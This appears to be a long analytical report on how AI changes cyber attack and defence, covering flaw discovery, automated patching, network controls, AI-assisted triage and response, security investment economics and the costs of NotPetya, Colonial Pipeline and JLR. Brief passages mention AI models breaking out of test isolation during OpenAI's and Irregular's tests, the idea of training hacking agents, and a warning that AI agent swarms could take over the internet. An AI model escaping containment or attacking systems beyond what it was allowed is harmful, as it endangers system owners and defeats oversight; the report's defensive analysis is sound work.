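As attackers and defenders get better at finding flaws together, the danger rises and then falls. If there are 100 flaws and each side has a 10% chance of finding any given one, attackers find ten, defenders have fixed one of those, and nine are left. At 50%, attackers find 50 and defenders have fixed 25 of them, which leaves 25. At 90%, attackers find 90, but defenders have fixed 81 of them, so only nine are left.

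Whether the decline is enough depends on how many flaws a program has, since an attacker may need only one. At 90%, attackers still have at least one usable flaw about 38% of the time if the program has five flaws, and are almost certain to have one if it has 100. Even at 99%, the probability for a program with 100 flaws is about 63%. Defenders of large, old programs therefore have to find nearly every flaw before discovery alone makes those programs safe, and programmers keep adding new flaws as they change the code.

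The result also depends on how much the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlap. The formula assumes that the two groups search independently, but if they use similar models, they will probably find similar flaws. If both find the same half of the flaws, defenders can fix every flaw the attackers know about, but if they find different halves, defenders can fix none of them.

Some evidence suggests substantial overlap in the flaws that different searchers find. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, another company, AISLE, had found and fixed an OpenSSL vulnerability well before Anthropic reported it. Stenberg expects that someone else would have reported the OSS Scanner findings if Anthropic had not. However, defenders mostly learn about overlap with other defenders, because attackers do not publish what they find.

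The speed of patch installation can reverse the result. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, 2022) models the discovery of flaws separately from the race to patch or exploit them. Even after defenders find a flaw, attackers can still use it against systems that lack the patch. The table extends the earlier example to a case in which each system has installed only half of the patches, and every patch reveals its flaw to attackers. All the numbers are invented.

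| Probability that each side finds a flaw | Open flaws if everyone installs every patch | Open flaws per system if half the patches are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 54 |
| 99% | 1 | about 50 |

At 90%, defenders have found 90 flaws, but each system still lacks 45 of the patches. Attackers know about all 45 of those flaws, as well as the nine that defenders missed. When operators install patches slowly, better discovery barely reduces the danger, even if defenders find almost every flaw. These systems would have been safer if nobody had looked. This is the worst case, because it assumes that attackers study every patch, which they won't. It still explains how the same discoveries can make a self-updating browser safer and a factory controller that nobody updates more dangerous.

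### Automated repair

If repair is too slow, AI might speed it up too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that found and patched flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software, and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

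The low cost is encouraging, but a maintainer might still reject a patch that passes a competition's tests. The patch might remove the flaw but break a feature that some customers depend on, or fix one instance of a mistake and leave a similar one next to it. Models have since become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic reports that scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. There is no comparable figure for how often maintainers accept AI patches unchanged.

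curl's experience suggests that it is a minority. Many of the OSS Scanner reports included a suggested patch, and some were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published his results. Reports now usually come with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce and which maintainers can turn into a test for the patch.

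Developers have left the final decision on patches to people. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that a person must review and approve every patch from Claude Security. This rule is sensible, since one of the 45 curl reports recommended a change that would have made the program less secure. It also means that a project can accept only as many patches as its reviewers can check. Automated patch writing helps most where a project already has good tests, because reviewers can spend less time checking that nothing else has broken.

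### Preventing flaws and paying for repairs

Preventing a flaw while writing a program avoids having to develop, release and install a patch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent a common type of programming mistake, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In older languages such as C, programmers have to avoid these mistakes themselves. Google reported in 2024 that such mistakes accounted for 24% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019, after its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages.

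The benefit of memory-safe languages varies between programs. Roughly two-thirds of the CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) on Anthropic's dashboard describe memory errors. But Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities (17.3%) that curl confirmed in 2026. Anthropic's list may overstate the share across all software, because it includes many programs written in C and because memory errors that crash a program are easy to verify. The curl figure may understate how much these errors matter, since curl's most serious flaw of the autumn was a memory error.

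AI has made it much cheaper to translate old programs into safer languages. Someone reportedly spent $8,600 to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Stenberg objects that the copy lacks more than 200 bug fixes the curl team made in the same period, and that it has no experienced team to maintain it. His objections are much weaker for new code, where Google concentrated its effort, because writing new parts in a safer language reduces future flaws without discarding decades of fixes.

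Maintainers also need money and, above all, time. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude. Some of the credits will support work that makes whole classes of attack impossible, which could have more lasting value than fixing flaws one at a time. But credits can't pay a volunteer to take a day off work and review patches, and they may add to the backlog of unfixed flaws if recipients use them mainly for more scanning. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, so cash for reviewers would probably prevent more attacks than the same amount spent on finding more flaws.

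### Building attackers for defence

Some researchers want defenders to go further and train AI agents to carry out attacks. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of flaws doesn't show how an attacker would combine them or which are worth exploiting. Companies already pay penetration testers to find this out, but there are too few testers to examine every small or neglected system. An attacker with an open-weight model can try thousands of these systems, even if almost every attempt fails.

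Zhuo and colleagues propose training agents on cyber ranges, where they can learn from whether each attack succeeds. Developers would test every version, restrict the most capable ones to isolated and audited ranges, and record everything they do. They would then use the records to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release those agents more widely.

Having models attack a system, as well as read its code, can reduce the work of validation, because a successful attack proves that the flaw matters. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform. Reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but it was also the noisiest and took the most human time, because experienced engineers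 had to sort the warnings. When the models attacked the running system, they found a real path to other users' data that engineers considered unlikely to come up in a routine review. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time.

However, the institute used existing models, which weakens the case for training specialised attackers. In February, Zhuo and colleagues cited 28.9% as the best CyberGym score. General-purpose models have since passed 85%. Defenders who want a capable attacker for their own tests may no longer need to build one, and every specialised agent is another model that someone could steal or leak.

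The real break-ins during OpenAI's and Irregular's tests showed that isolation is also harder than the proposal suggests. Zhuo and colleagues accept that strict isolation requires serious investment, and that keeping such agents out of criminals' hands would be even harder than building them. Purely defensive agents may also be hard to build, because patching and exploiting flaws require many of the same skills.

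They also consider the objection that attackers might avoid AI because it is unreliable, and reply that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools when these were cheap enough. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn supports this reply. A more practical limit is that someone still has to fix the flaws the agent finds. AISI attacked its own platform, so the people who learned of the weakness could fix it themselves. If the agent attacks a copy of software that volunteers maintain, the flaw it finds has to wait with all the other reported flaws until the volunteers can fix it.

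## Protecting networks, and how much to spend on it

An organisation that uses software written by others usually can't fix the code, but it can decide which machines can be reached from the internet, who may log in and how soon to install patches. Such measures cost money and make work harder for staff, so each organisation has to decide how far to take them.

### What the agencies advised in 2026

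In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. CyberScoop noted that the statement cited no classified sources for that timeline. The agencies asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who has access, and expect some breaches and prepare for them. They admitted that none of this advice was new.

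When the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks on 24 November, it said that established controls still work but that organisations neglecting them have less margin for error, according to Martin. A week later, after two models had solved the Zero Energy range, the agency sounded more urgent. According to KBY Technologies, it now thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks. It thought the most vulnerable were companies that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls, or the more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, and regards any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But it cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably get into any well-protected organisation.

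### Which controls do faster attackers weaken?

Strong authentication remains effective. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone, but a convincing fake login page can trick people into giving away both. A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine site, so the user has nothing to type into a fake one. The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, particularly for administrators and remote access.

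Trying faster doesn't help an attacker guess a passkey, but AI agents are good at finding the old account or forgotten key that an organisation never brought under its new login rules. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic means, including exposed login details.

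Taking systems off the internet also holds up, and it protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose that each exposed service has a 2% chance of containing a weakness that an attacker would find. A company with 50 such services has a 64% chance of at least one opening, while a company with ten has an 18% chance. If AI makes the search twice as thorough, so that the 2% becomes 4%, the figures rise to 87% and 34%. The smaller company is still better off than the larger one was before AI. (These numbers are invented and treat the services as independent.)

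New Zealand's NCSC calls this one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits aimed at an organisation. Britain's NCSC suggests moving many systems behind identity checks or a virtual private network (VPN), which lets only approved users connect. The VPN's own gateway still faces the internet, so it becomes the system that most needs prompt patches. If an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, Britain's NCSC advises replacing or removing it and, until then, assuming that someone may already have broken in.

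Patching suffers most from faster attackers, because defenders have to fix a flaw before someone exploits it. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", whereas exploited vulnerabilities typically stay unpatched for about three months. Few organisations can patch every system that quickly. A company that installs every patch immediately has no time to test it, and a faulty patch can stop the business just as an attack can. It makes sense to accept that risk for a VPN gateway, which faces the internet, but to take time to test patches for an internal payroll system. In May, the NCSC also told organisations that patching known flaws and controlling access mattered more for most of them than looking for zero-days, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

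Limiting privileges means letting each person and program do only what their job requires. If an accountant's login can't install software on a server, a criminal who steals it can't use it to do so either. Human attackers used to overlook many leftover permissions, such as a contractor's administrator account from three years ago. AI agents can keep searching for longer and overlook fewer of them, so organisations have to review permissions more often and remove any that are no longer needed.

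Defenders have to detect and evict an intruder before the attack is complete. A 15-hour attack, about the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, would be over by nine on Saturday morning if it started at six on Friday evening, and a security team that works office hours would not learn of it until Monday. The noise that the attackers' frameworks make helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the network at night. Defenders also have to invalidate stolen passwords when they remove the intruder's software, or the attacker can use them to resume the attack.

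### Do established controls still stop most attacks?

Many security professionals think so. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed several who object to what they see as fatalism. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the break-ins by AI models seriously, but complains that people are using them to support poorly reasoned arguments about doom when companies should be strengthening their systems. Dario Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

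Their best evidence is the NCSC's finding that good practice would have prevented nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen. But preventable attacks can still succeed, because a large organisation may have thousands of machines and an attacker needs only one where good practice wasn't followed.

Zero Energy is the main evidence on the other side, but it had no human responders, so it doesn't show how much a full set of controls would have helped. The sceptics are probably right about the attackers of autumn 2026. Whether they will still be right a year later depends largely on detection and response, which the range left out.

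### Measured results for AI-assisted detection

Security teams get far more warnings than they can investigate, which is why many defensive AI tools begin by sorting them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested such a tool with 167 professional analysts, who had to pick out the malicious messages among emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked unaided. Another saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that AI was involved.

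In normal use, the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless and shows analysts only the rest. Bono calculated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute this way as they would unaided. About 83% of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had closed. The calculation assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the study. At 80% accuracy, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples, the gain is fivefold, and it falls to about threefold if a fifth of the emails are malicious instead of an eighth. Microsoft employs Bono and sells the agent, but even a threefold gain would be valuable to an overworked team.

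In the trial, Bono also tested what happens when the agent is wrong by changing its verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and giving a plausible reason. Unaided analysts missed 17% of these emails, while analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46%. He concludes that having people check what the agent has cleared achieves little, since they tend to agree with it. The same results could also support having analysts check a sample of the cleared emails without seeing the verdict. Otherwise, an attacker who learns how to fool the agent can keep sending messages that no analyst will look at.

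*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests a harder task, investigating possible break-ins. An AI agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks, missing 14 out of 475, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. Experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, although those ranges come from general operational data, not the same cases. If only ten of 1,000 alerts are real, an agent with these rates would pass on about ten real attacks and 263 false alarms, so fewer than one in 25 of its warnings would be genuine. Checking those warnings is far better than reading all 1,000 alerts, but they are a poor basis for letting the agent shut down machines by itself.

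### Letting AI respond

Several teams have nonetheless tried letting AI control the response to attacks on simulated networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on several such networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that could change settings, watch for intruders and respond. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals when alone and between 0% and 55% against the defenders.

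In one arrangement, a single defending agent guarded a machine on an important route through the network. In another, every machine had its own agent, and in a third, one agent had full control of all the machines. With the most effective arrangement, the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to zero on both a six-machine and a 30-machine network. On a simulated military intelligence network, the number of captured machines fell from 16 to zero. On a simulated company network, however, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

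A smaller model did almost as well on the simple networks, which is good news for organisations that can't send their data to an outside company. On the company network, fast detection didn't help much because the response was bad. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

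*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) limited the damage a bad response could do by letting its agents request only actions from a fixed list, in a fixed format. The system rejected anything else. In 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack on a small network, the agents blocked the right traffic and contained the attack 13 times. Four times the system rejected a badly formatted report, and once the agent decided to do nothing. With five failures in 18 trials, this defence is useful as one layer among several but is not reliable enough to use alone.

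These tests mostly measure how far the attacker got, but companies also care whether the defender broke anything. David Chismon, an NCSC official, gives this risk as one of his main reasons for expecting AI to favour attackers in the short term. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works and loses little when one fails. A defender's software often can't determine whether it has succeeded, and because it acts on the systems it is supposed to protect, blocking the wrong connection may cause the outage the attacker wanted. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an exercise in which AI cut the share of false positives from 70% to 35%, but analysts still had to reverse some unintended blocks.

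Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising reports about attackers. The NCSC's framework for going further is based on how widely an action would reach, how much it could disrupt, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the result would be. By that standard, an agent could reasonably suspend one employee's login overnight, since a colleague can restore it in the morning, but a person should approve disconnecting a hospital's records system.

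### The Gordon–Loeb model

Night staff, new software and the replacement of old systems all cost money. The best-known model of how much to spend comes from the economists Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It concerns one company protecting one set of information. Without further spending, the probability of a breach is v, and a breach would cost the company L. Spending an amount z reduces the probability to S(z,v). The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

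[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The term in square brackets is the reduction in the probability of a breach. Multiplying it by L gives the loss the company can expect to avoid, and subtracting the cost, z, gives the net benefit. The model assumes that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the company should keep spending until the next dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

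For two broad classes of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37% of the expected loss vL. This is a ceiling, and the best amount is often much lower, though people sometimes treat 37% as a target. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that mathematicians later extended the result to many other forms of S, while other researchers found forms for which it fails.

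As an invented example, take S = v/(αz + 1), a loss of $10 million, and α = 0.00001 per dollar. The parameter α measures how productive the spending is. At this value, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, and halving it again takes another $200,000. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

and a remaining probability of √(v/(αL)).

| Situation | Best spending | Remaining risk of a breach | Spending plus remaining expected loss |
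|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.2 | $347,000 | 4.5% | $794,000 |
| v = 0.4 | $532,000 | 6.3% | $1.16 million |
| v = 0.4, defence twice as productive | $397,000 | 4.5% | $844,000 |
| v = 0.4, defence half as productive | $694,000 | 8.9% | $1.59 million |

If AI-enabled attackers double the initial risk from 0.2 to 0.4, the company should spend about 50% more and still accept a higher remaining risk than before, because keeping it at 4.5% with the old tools would cost more than it saved. If defence also becomes twice as productive, for instance because AI sorts the alerts, the remaining risk returns to 4.5%. The last row shows the opposite case, in which attackers learn to get around what the company buys.

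The ceiling can be far above the best amount to spend. In the example, at v = 0.4, the ceiling of 37% of the expected loss is about $1.47 million, nearly three times the best amount.

In this example, spending always rises with vulnerability, but that isn't true for the second class of functions, S = v^(αz+1). There, the same company would spend about $2.1 million if v were 0.9 and nothing if v were 0.99, because protecting something so exposed costs more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. This result gives an economic reason for the advice on old systems. When faster attackers make a breach of an unpatchable server almost certain, taking it offline is likely to be a better use of money than adding protection around it.

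The hardest input to estimate is how effectively spending reduces risk. *How Does AI Transform Cyber Risk Management?* (Zeijlemaker, Lemiesa and colleagues, 2025) reports research involving over 200 executives in which only 15% of investments in managing cyber risk were effective as complexity grew. If that figure is even roughly right, many companies would gain more by spending their current budget better than by increasing it.

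### What the model leaves out

The basic model treats v as known. A company that relies on last year's estimate of 0.2 when the true figure is now 0.4 would spend $347,000 and face a risk of 8.9%. Its total expected cost would be about $1.24 million, 7% more than if it had known the true figure. In this example, then, a moderate error in v adds little to the total cost. Errors in the size of a rare, ruinous loss may matter more, because a bankrupt company can't offset that loss with better years.

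The model is also static. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to cover attacks that come in waves and the timing of spending. Timing matters if a newly published exploit brings a month of intense attacks, because money budgeted the previous year may arrive too late.

In the original version, attackers don't react to what the defender does. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers also invest, which makes the defender's spending less effective but raises the amount the defender should spend. The last row of the table shows the same pattern.

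Attackers can also switch targets. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the model to attacks that a defence diverts to someone else. If a burglar alarm just sends the burglar next door, the street is no safer, and neighbours can spend too much trying to outdo each other. The same can happen when criminals pick the weakest of several companies. Automation probably makes this less common, because an attacker who can try every company doesn't need to choose between them.

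Much of a company's risk comes through suppliers. A retailer may protect its own network perfectly and still lose its data through a payroll provider that thousands of other companies use. The retailer can barely reduce that risk by spending more. The provider could reduce it for all its customers at once, but it may set its security budget based only on what a breach would cost the provider itself.

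### Why companies spend too little

Harm to others is the clearest reason a company may spend too little on security. Suppose the company with v = 0.4 would lose $10 million in a breach and its customers would lose another $10 million. It spends $532,000 because it considers only its own loss. The best amount given both losses is $794,000, which would lower the risk of a breach from 6.3% to 4.5%, but the company has no financial reason to spend the extra $262,000.

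Customers could close the gap by paying more for a safer supplier, but they usually can't tell how safe a supplier is. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical model published by the Bank of Canada, companies underinvest because their clients can't observe their security. Security also competes with spending whose results are visible. The NCSC's November 2026 announcement *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find their long-standing weaknesses.

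The Bank of Canada's model has two remedies: a minimum level of security, and consumer protection that shifts losses from clients to companies. In the invented example, a company liable for its customers' $10 million would choose to spend $794,000 without a regulator working out the figure. Liability fails when the company can't pay. A small software supplier whose flaw shuts down a hundred hospitals would go bankrupt long before it compensated them, so it has no reason to worry about losses beyond that point. A minimum standard applies to the small supplier too, but the regulator has to choose the right controls and keep them current. A rule from 2024 that allowed 14 days for urgent patches would already look generous.

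The European Union uses both standards and penalties. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of products to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. It set September 2026 as the start date for reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, and December 2027 for most other duties. Both laws are too recent to have much of a record.

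Older laws offer some evidence, though not about AI. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti studied American state laws that make companies tell people when their data has been stolen. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, but the laws only require companies to give customers information they lack, not to protect anything.

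A subsidy avoids the problem of companies that can't pay, but it also covers spending that they would have made anyway. If the government paid half the cost of security in the example, the company would choose the better figure of $794,000, and taxpayers would contribute $397,000 to get $262,000 of additional protection. Grants for specific improvements at hospitals, water companies and other organisations with little money would waste less.

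Shared services make defence more productive. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, brought together staff from nine government organisations to scan their public code with leading AI models. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. Some were already known and under control, while others were serious and new. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The £13,000 excludes the time of the experts who checked the findings, which probably cost more.

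The teams found that the choice of model mattered less than how they divided the work, and that methods developed in one department could be reused in others. A town council would struggle to work this out alone. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a service in which AI agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon advises organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means instead of waiting for autonomous defence.

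## Limiting the damage of attacks that succeed

Good defences stop most attacks, but not all. The harm from a successful attack depends on how many systems and victims it reaches and how long services are down. Some of the harm may also be irreversible, such as a stolen secret, a destroyed machine or an injury.

Suppose, using invented numbers, an attack costs a manufacturer $10 million for investigators, lawyers and new equipment, plus $3 million for each day that production stops. A 30-day outage then costs $100 million and an 8-day outage costs $34 million. Recovering in 8 days instead of 30 cuts the damage by 66%, about as much as preventing two out of three such attacks.

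In the same example, if the manufacturer has a 5% chance of such an attack each year, the faster recovery saves it an average of $3.3 million a year, which is the most it should spend annually on backups and drills. If AI-enabled attackers raise the chance to 10%, that limit doubles to $6.6 million. Real outages, however, rarely cost the same every day. The first days may cost less if the company has stock to sell, and later ones may cost more if customers leave for good.

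| Part of the damage | Measures that reduce it |
|---|---|
| Extent | Separated networks; access that staff can revoke quickly |
| Duration | Offline, tested backups; manual operation; spare capacity; incident plans and outside help |
| Irreversible harm | Storing less data; spare equipment; safety devices that work without a computer |

### Three attacks and their costs

The best evidence on damage comes from attacks that had little or nothing to do with AI. NotPetya in 2017 and the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021 did not involve AI. When analysts estimated the cost of the 2025 attack that stopped factories at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the company had not said what kind of attack it was, and press reports of the estimate don't mention AI. These cases are still useful because an outage costs a company about the same whatever tools the attacker used.

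Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a piece of harmful software, to paralyse Ukrainian organisations. It entered through widely used Ukrainian tax software, then spread by itself from multinational companies' Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers kept no record of the decryption keys, so paying the ransom could not restore anything. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) collected the losses that eight large companies reported. The last column compares each loss with the company's size.

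| Company | Reported loss | Loss as a share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | 0.68% |
| FedEx | $400 million | 1.21% |
| Maersk | $300 million | 0.44% |
| Mondelez | $180 million | 0.27% |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | 0.48% |
| Nuance | $92 million | 1.58% |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | 0.56% |
| WPP | $15 million | 0.04% |

These losses add up to about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, the companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers bore most of that loss. Many used up cash and borrowed from their banks, which let them keep paying staff and investing. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the victims' own suppliers or their customers' customers.

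In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days while drivers panic-bought fuel and filling stations ran dry. T&D World, a magazine for the electricity industry, puts the impact on the company at about $1 billion, which is hard to believe. If that were revenue lost over five days, it would imply sales of more than $70 billion a year.

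JLR's shutdown lasted much longer. The company stopped production for five weeks from 1 September 2025, at British factories that typically build about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the total cost at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. It estimated that JLR would bear more than half, and about 5,000 other businesses and their local economies the rest. The estimate excludes any ransom.

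Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that other analysts had put the losses at around £50 million a week. Over five weeks that comes to £250 million, far below the £950 million or more that the Centre's estimate implies for JLR alone. The gap is probably partly because the Centre included recovery costs and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026.

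The losses also spread in the opposite direction from NotPetya's. JLR's suppliers suffered most, because a carmaker that stops building cars stops buying parts, whereas NotPetya mainly hurt companies waiting for deliveries. The length of the shutdown may explain some of this, since a supplier can survive ten days without orders more easily than five weeks. Will Mayes, the Centre's chief executive, told Computer Weekly (*Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*) that people usually expect cyber risk to spread through shared software or cloud services. JLR's suppliers, however, lost money even though their own computers still worked.

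### Keeping an intrusion small

In a separated network, traffic between the parts has to pass through a few controlled points, so an intruder in the accounts office can't go straight to the factory's machines. This makes an attack less likely to succeed and limits the damage if an intruder gets into one part. WPP, an advertising group, lost a much smaller share of its assets to NotPetya than the other seven companies, and Crosignani and colleagues note that its systems were not fully integrated. But an advertising group also has no factories or warehouses to stop, so separation probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

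Colonial had partly separated its business computers from the ones that control the pipeline, but the two were still connected. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that a supervisor halted operations in case the attack spread to the controls. A month later, investigators had found no evidence that it had. T&D World adds that some control systems needed a business system that the attackers had locked. To keep a service running, operators need to know that an attack hasn't reached the controls, and the business and control systems must each work without the other.

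Revoking access also limits how far an attack spreads. NotPetya took passwords from unpatched computers and used them to enter and disable patched ones. A company that can cancel administrators' logins within minutes has a chance of stopping this kind of spread.

Attacks can move quickly even without AI. The attackers at Colonial Pipeline took nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a hearing on the attack. Automated attacks leave even less time for a duty engineer to find a manager and ask permission to disconnect something. Companies can save that time by deciding beforehand which accounts and connections staff may shut off without asking.

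### Backups and the order of repair

Maersk, the shipping company, had backups of almost all its servers when NotPetya struck, and they were only three to seven days old. But it had no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to which systems. Its roughly 150 domain controllers copied their data to one another, so any of them could replace a broken one. NotPetya wiped all of them at once except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected.

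Maersk's office in Ghana had too slow a connection to send the data to Britain, and nobody there had a British visa. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes an account of how an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to London with it. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

Maersk's arrangement protected it well against the failure of a single machine, but copies that stay connected can all fail together in an attack. At least one copy of everything needed for a restart has to be offline, or somewhere that an administrator's stolen login can't delete it. A drill in which staff rebuilt the network from backups alone would probably have shown what the backups lacked.

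Even good backups take time to use. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told senators that his company's backups were very good but that specialists still needed days to get through them. Staff have to find out what the attackers changed and check that the backups don't contain the attackers' software. Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems a month after the attack.

After an attack, companies have to choose what to restore first. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) began with systems that other businesses depended on. According to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 25 September, it had increased its capacity to process invoices so that it could pay suppliers, and its parts centre was returning to full operation so that garages could service customers' cars. The factories were still idle. This was probably the right order, because suppliers that went bankrupt during the shutdown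 couldn't have delivered parts when production restarted.

### Working without the computers

A company loses less each day if it can keep part of its service going by hand. Maersk's staff did so much manually that the volume of business fell by only 20%. At FedEx's European subsidiary, TNT Express, staff were still doing some work by hand six weeks after the attack, and customers still faced delays. Manual work keeps a company running while its computers are down, but it is slower and creates a backlog that staff have to enter into the computers later.

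Manual operation also needs people who know how to do it. Colonial ran some sections of its pipeline manually, but Blount said that many of the older workers who could do this had been retiring. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, argues in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart may have been one of Colonial's main failures. He recommends the US military's practice of preparing a primary, alternative, contingency and emergency method for every essential system. An ordinary company could not afford four methods for every system, but a hospital or a water utility should have at least one fallback that needs no network, and staff who have practised it.

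Spare capacity elsewhere can replace some of the supply lost in an attack. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University points out that East Coast refineries had been closing for two decades, which left the region more dependent on the Colonial pipeline. During the shutdown, the government let truck drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. But Colonial moves more than 100 million gallons a day, enough to fill about 11,000 large tanker trucks, so trucks could replace only a small part of it. Colonial's staff shortened the outage itself by keeping the pipeline under pressure and reading the gauges by hand, so that it could restart quickly.

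Colonial had an emergency plan and had rehearsed for cyberattacks, but Blount said the plan did not cover whether to pay a ransom. Executives had to decide that on the first day, before they knew how much of the network the attackers had reached.

### When many victims need help at once

Colonial got a lot of help. It called the FBI within hours, brought in the security company Mandiant, and dealt with most other agencies through a single channel at the Department of Energy. It also passed on technical traces of the attack, which CISA published so that other companies could look for them. Automated attacks make it more likely that criminals will hit fifty companies in the same week, and no victim could then count on this much attention.

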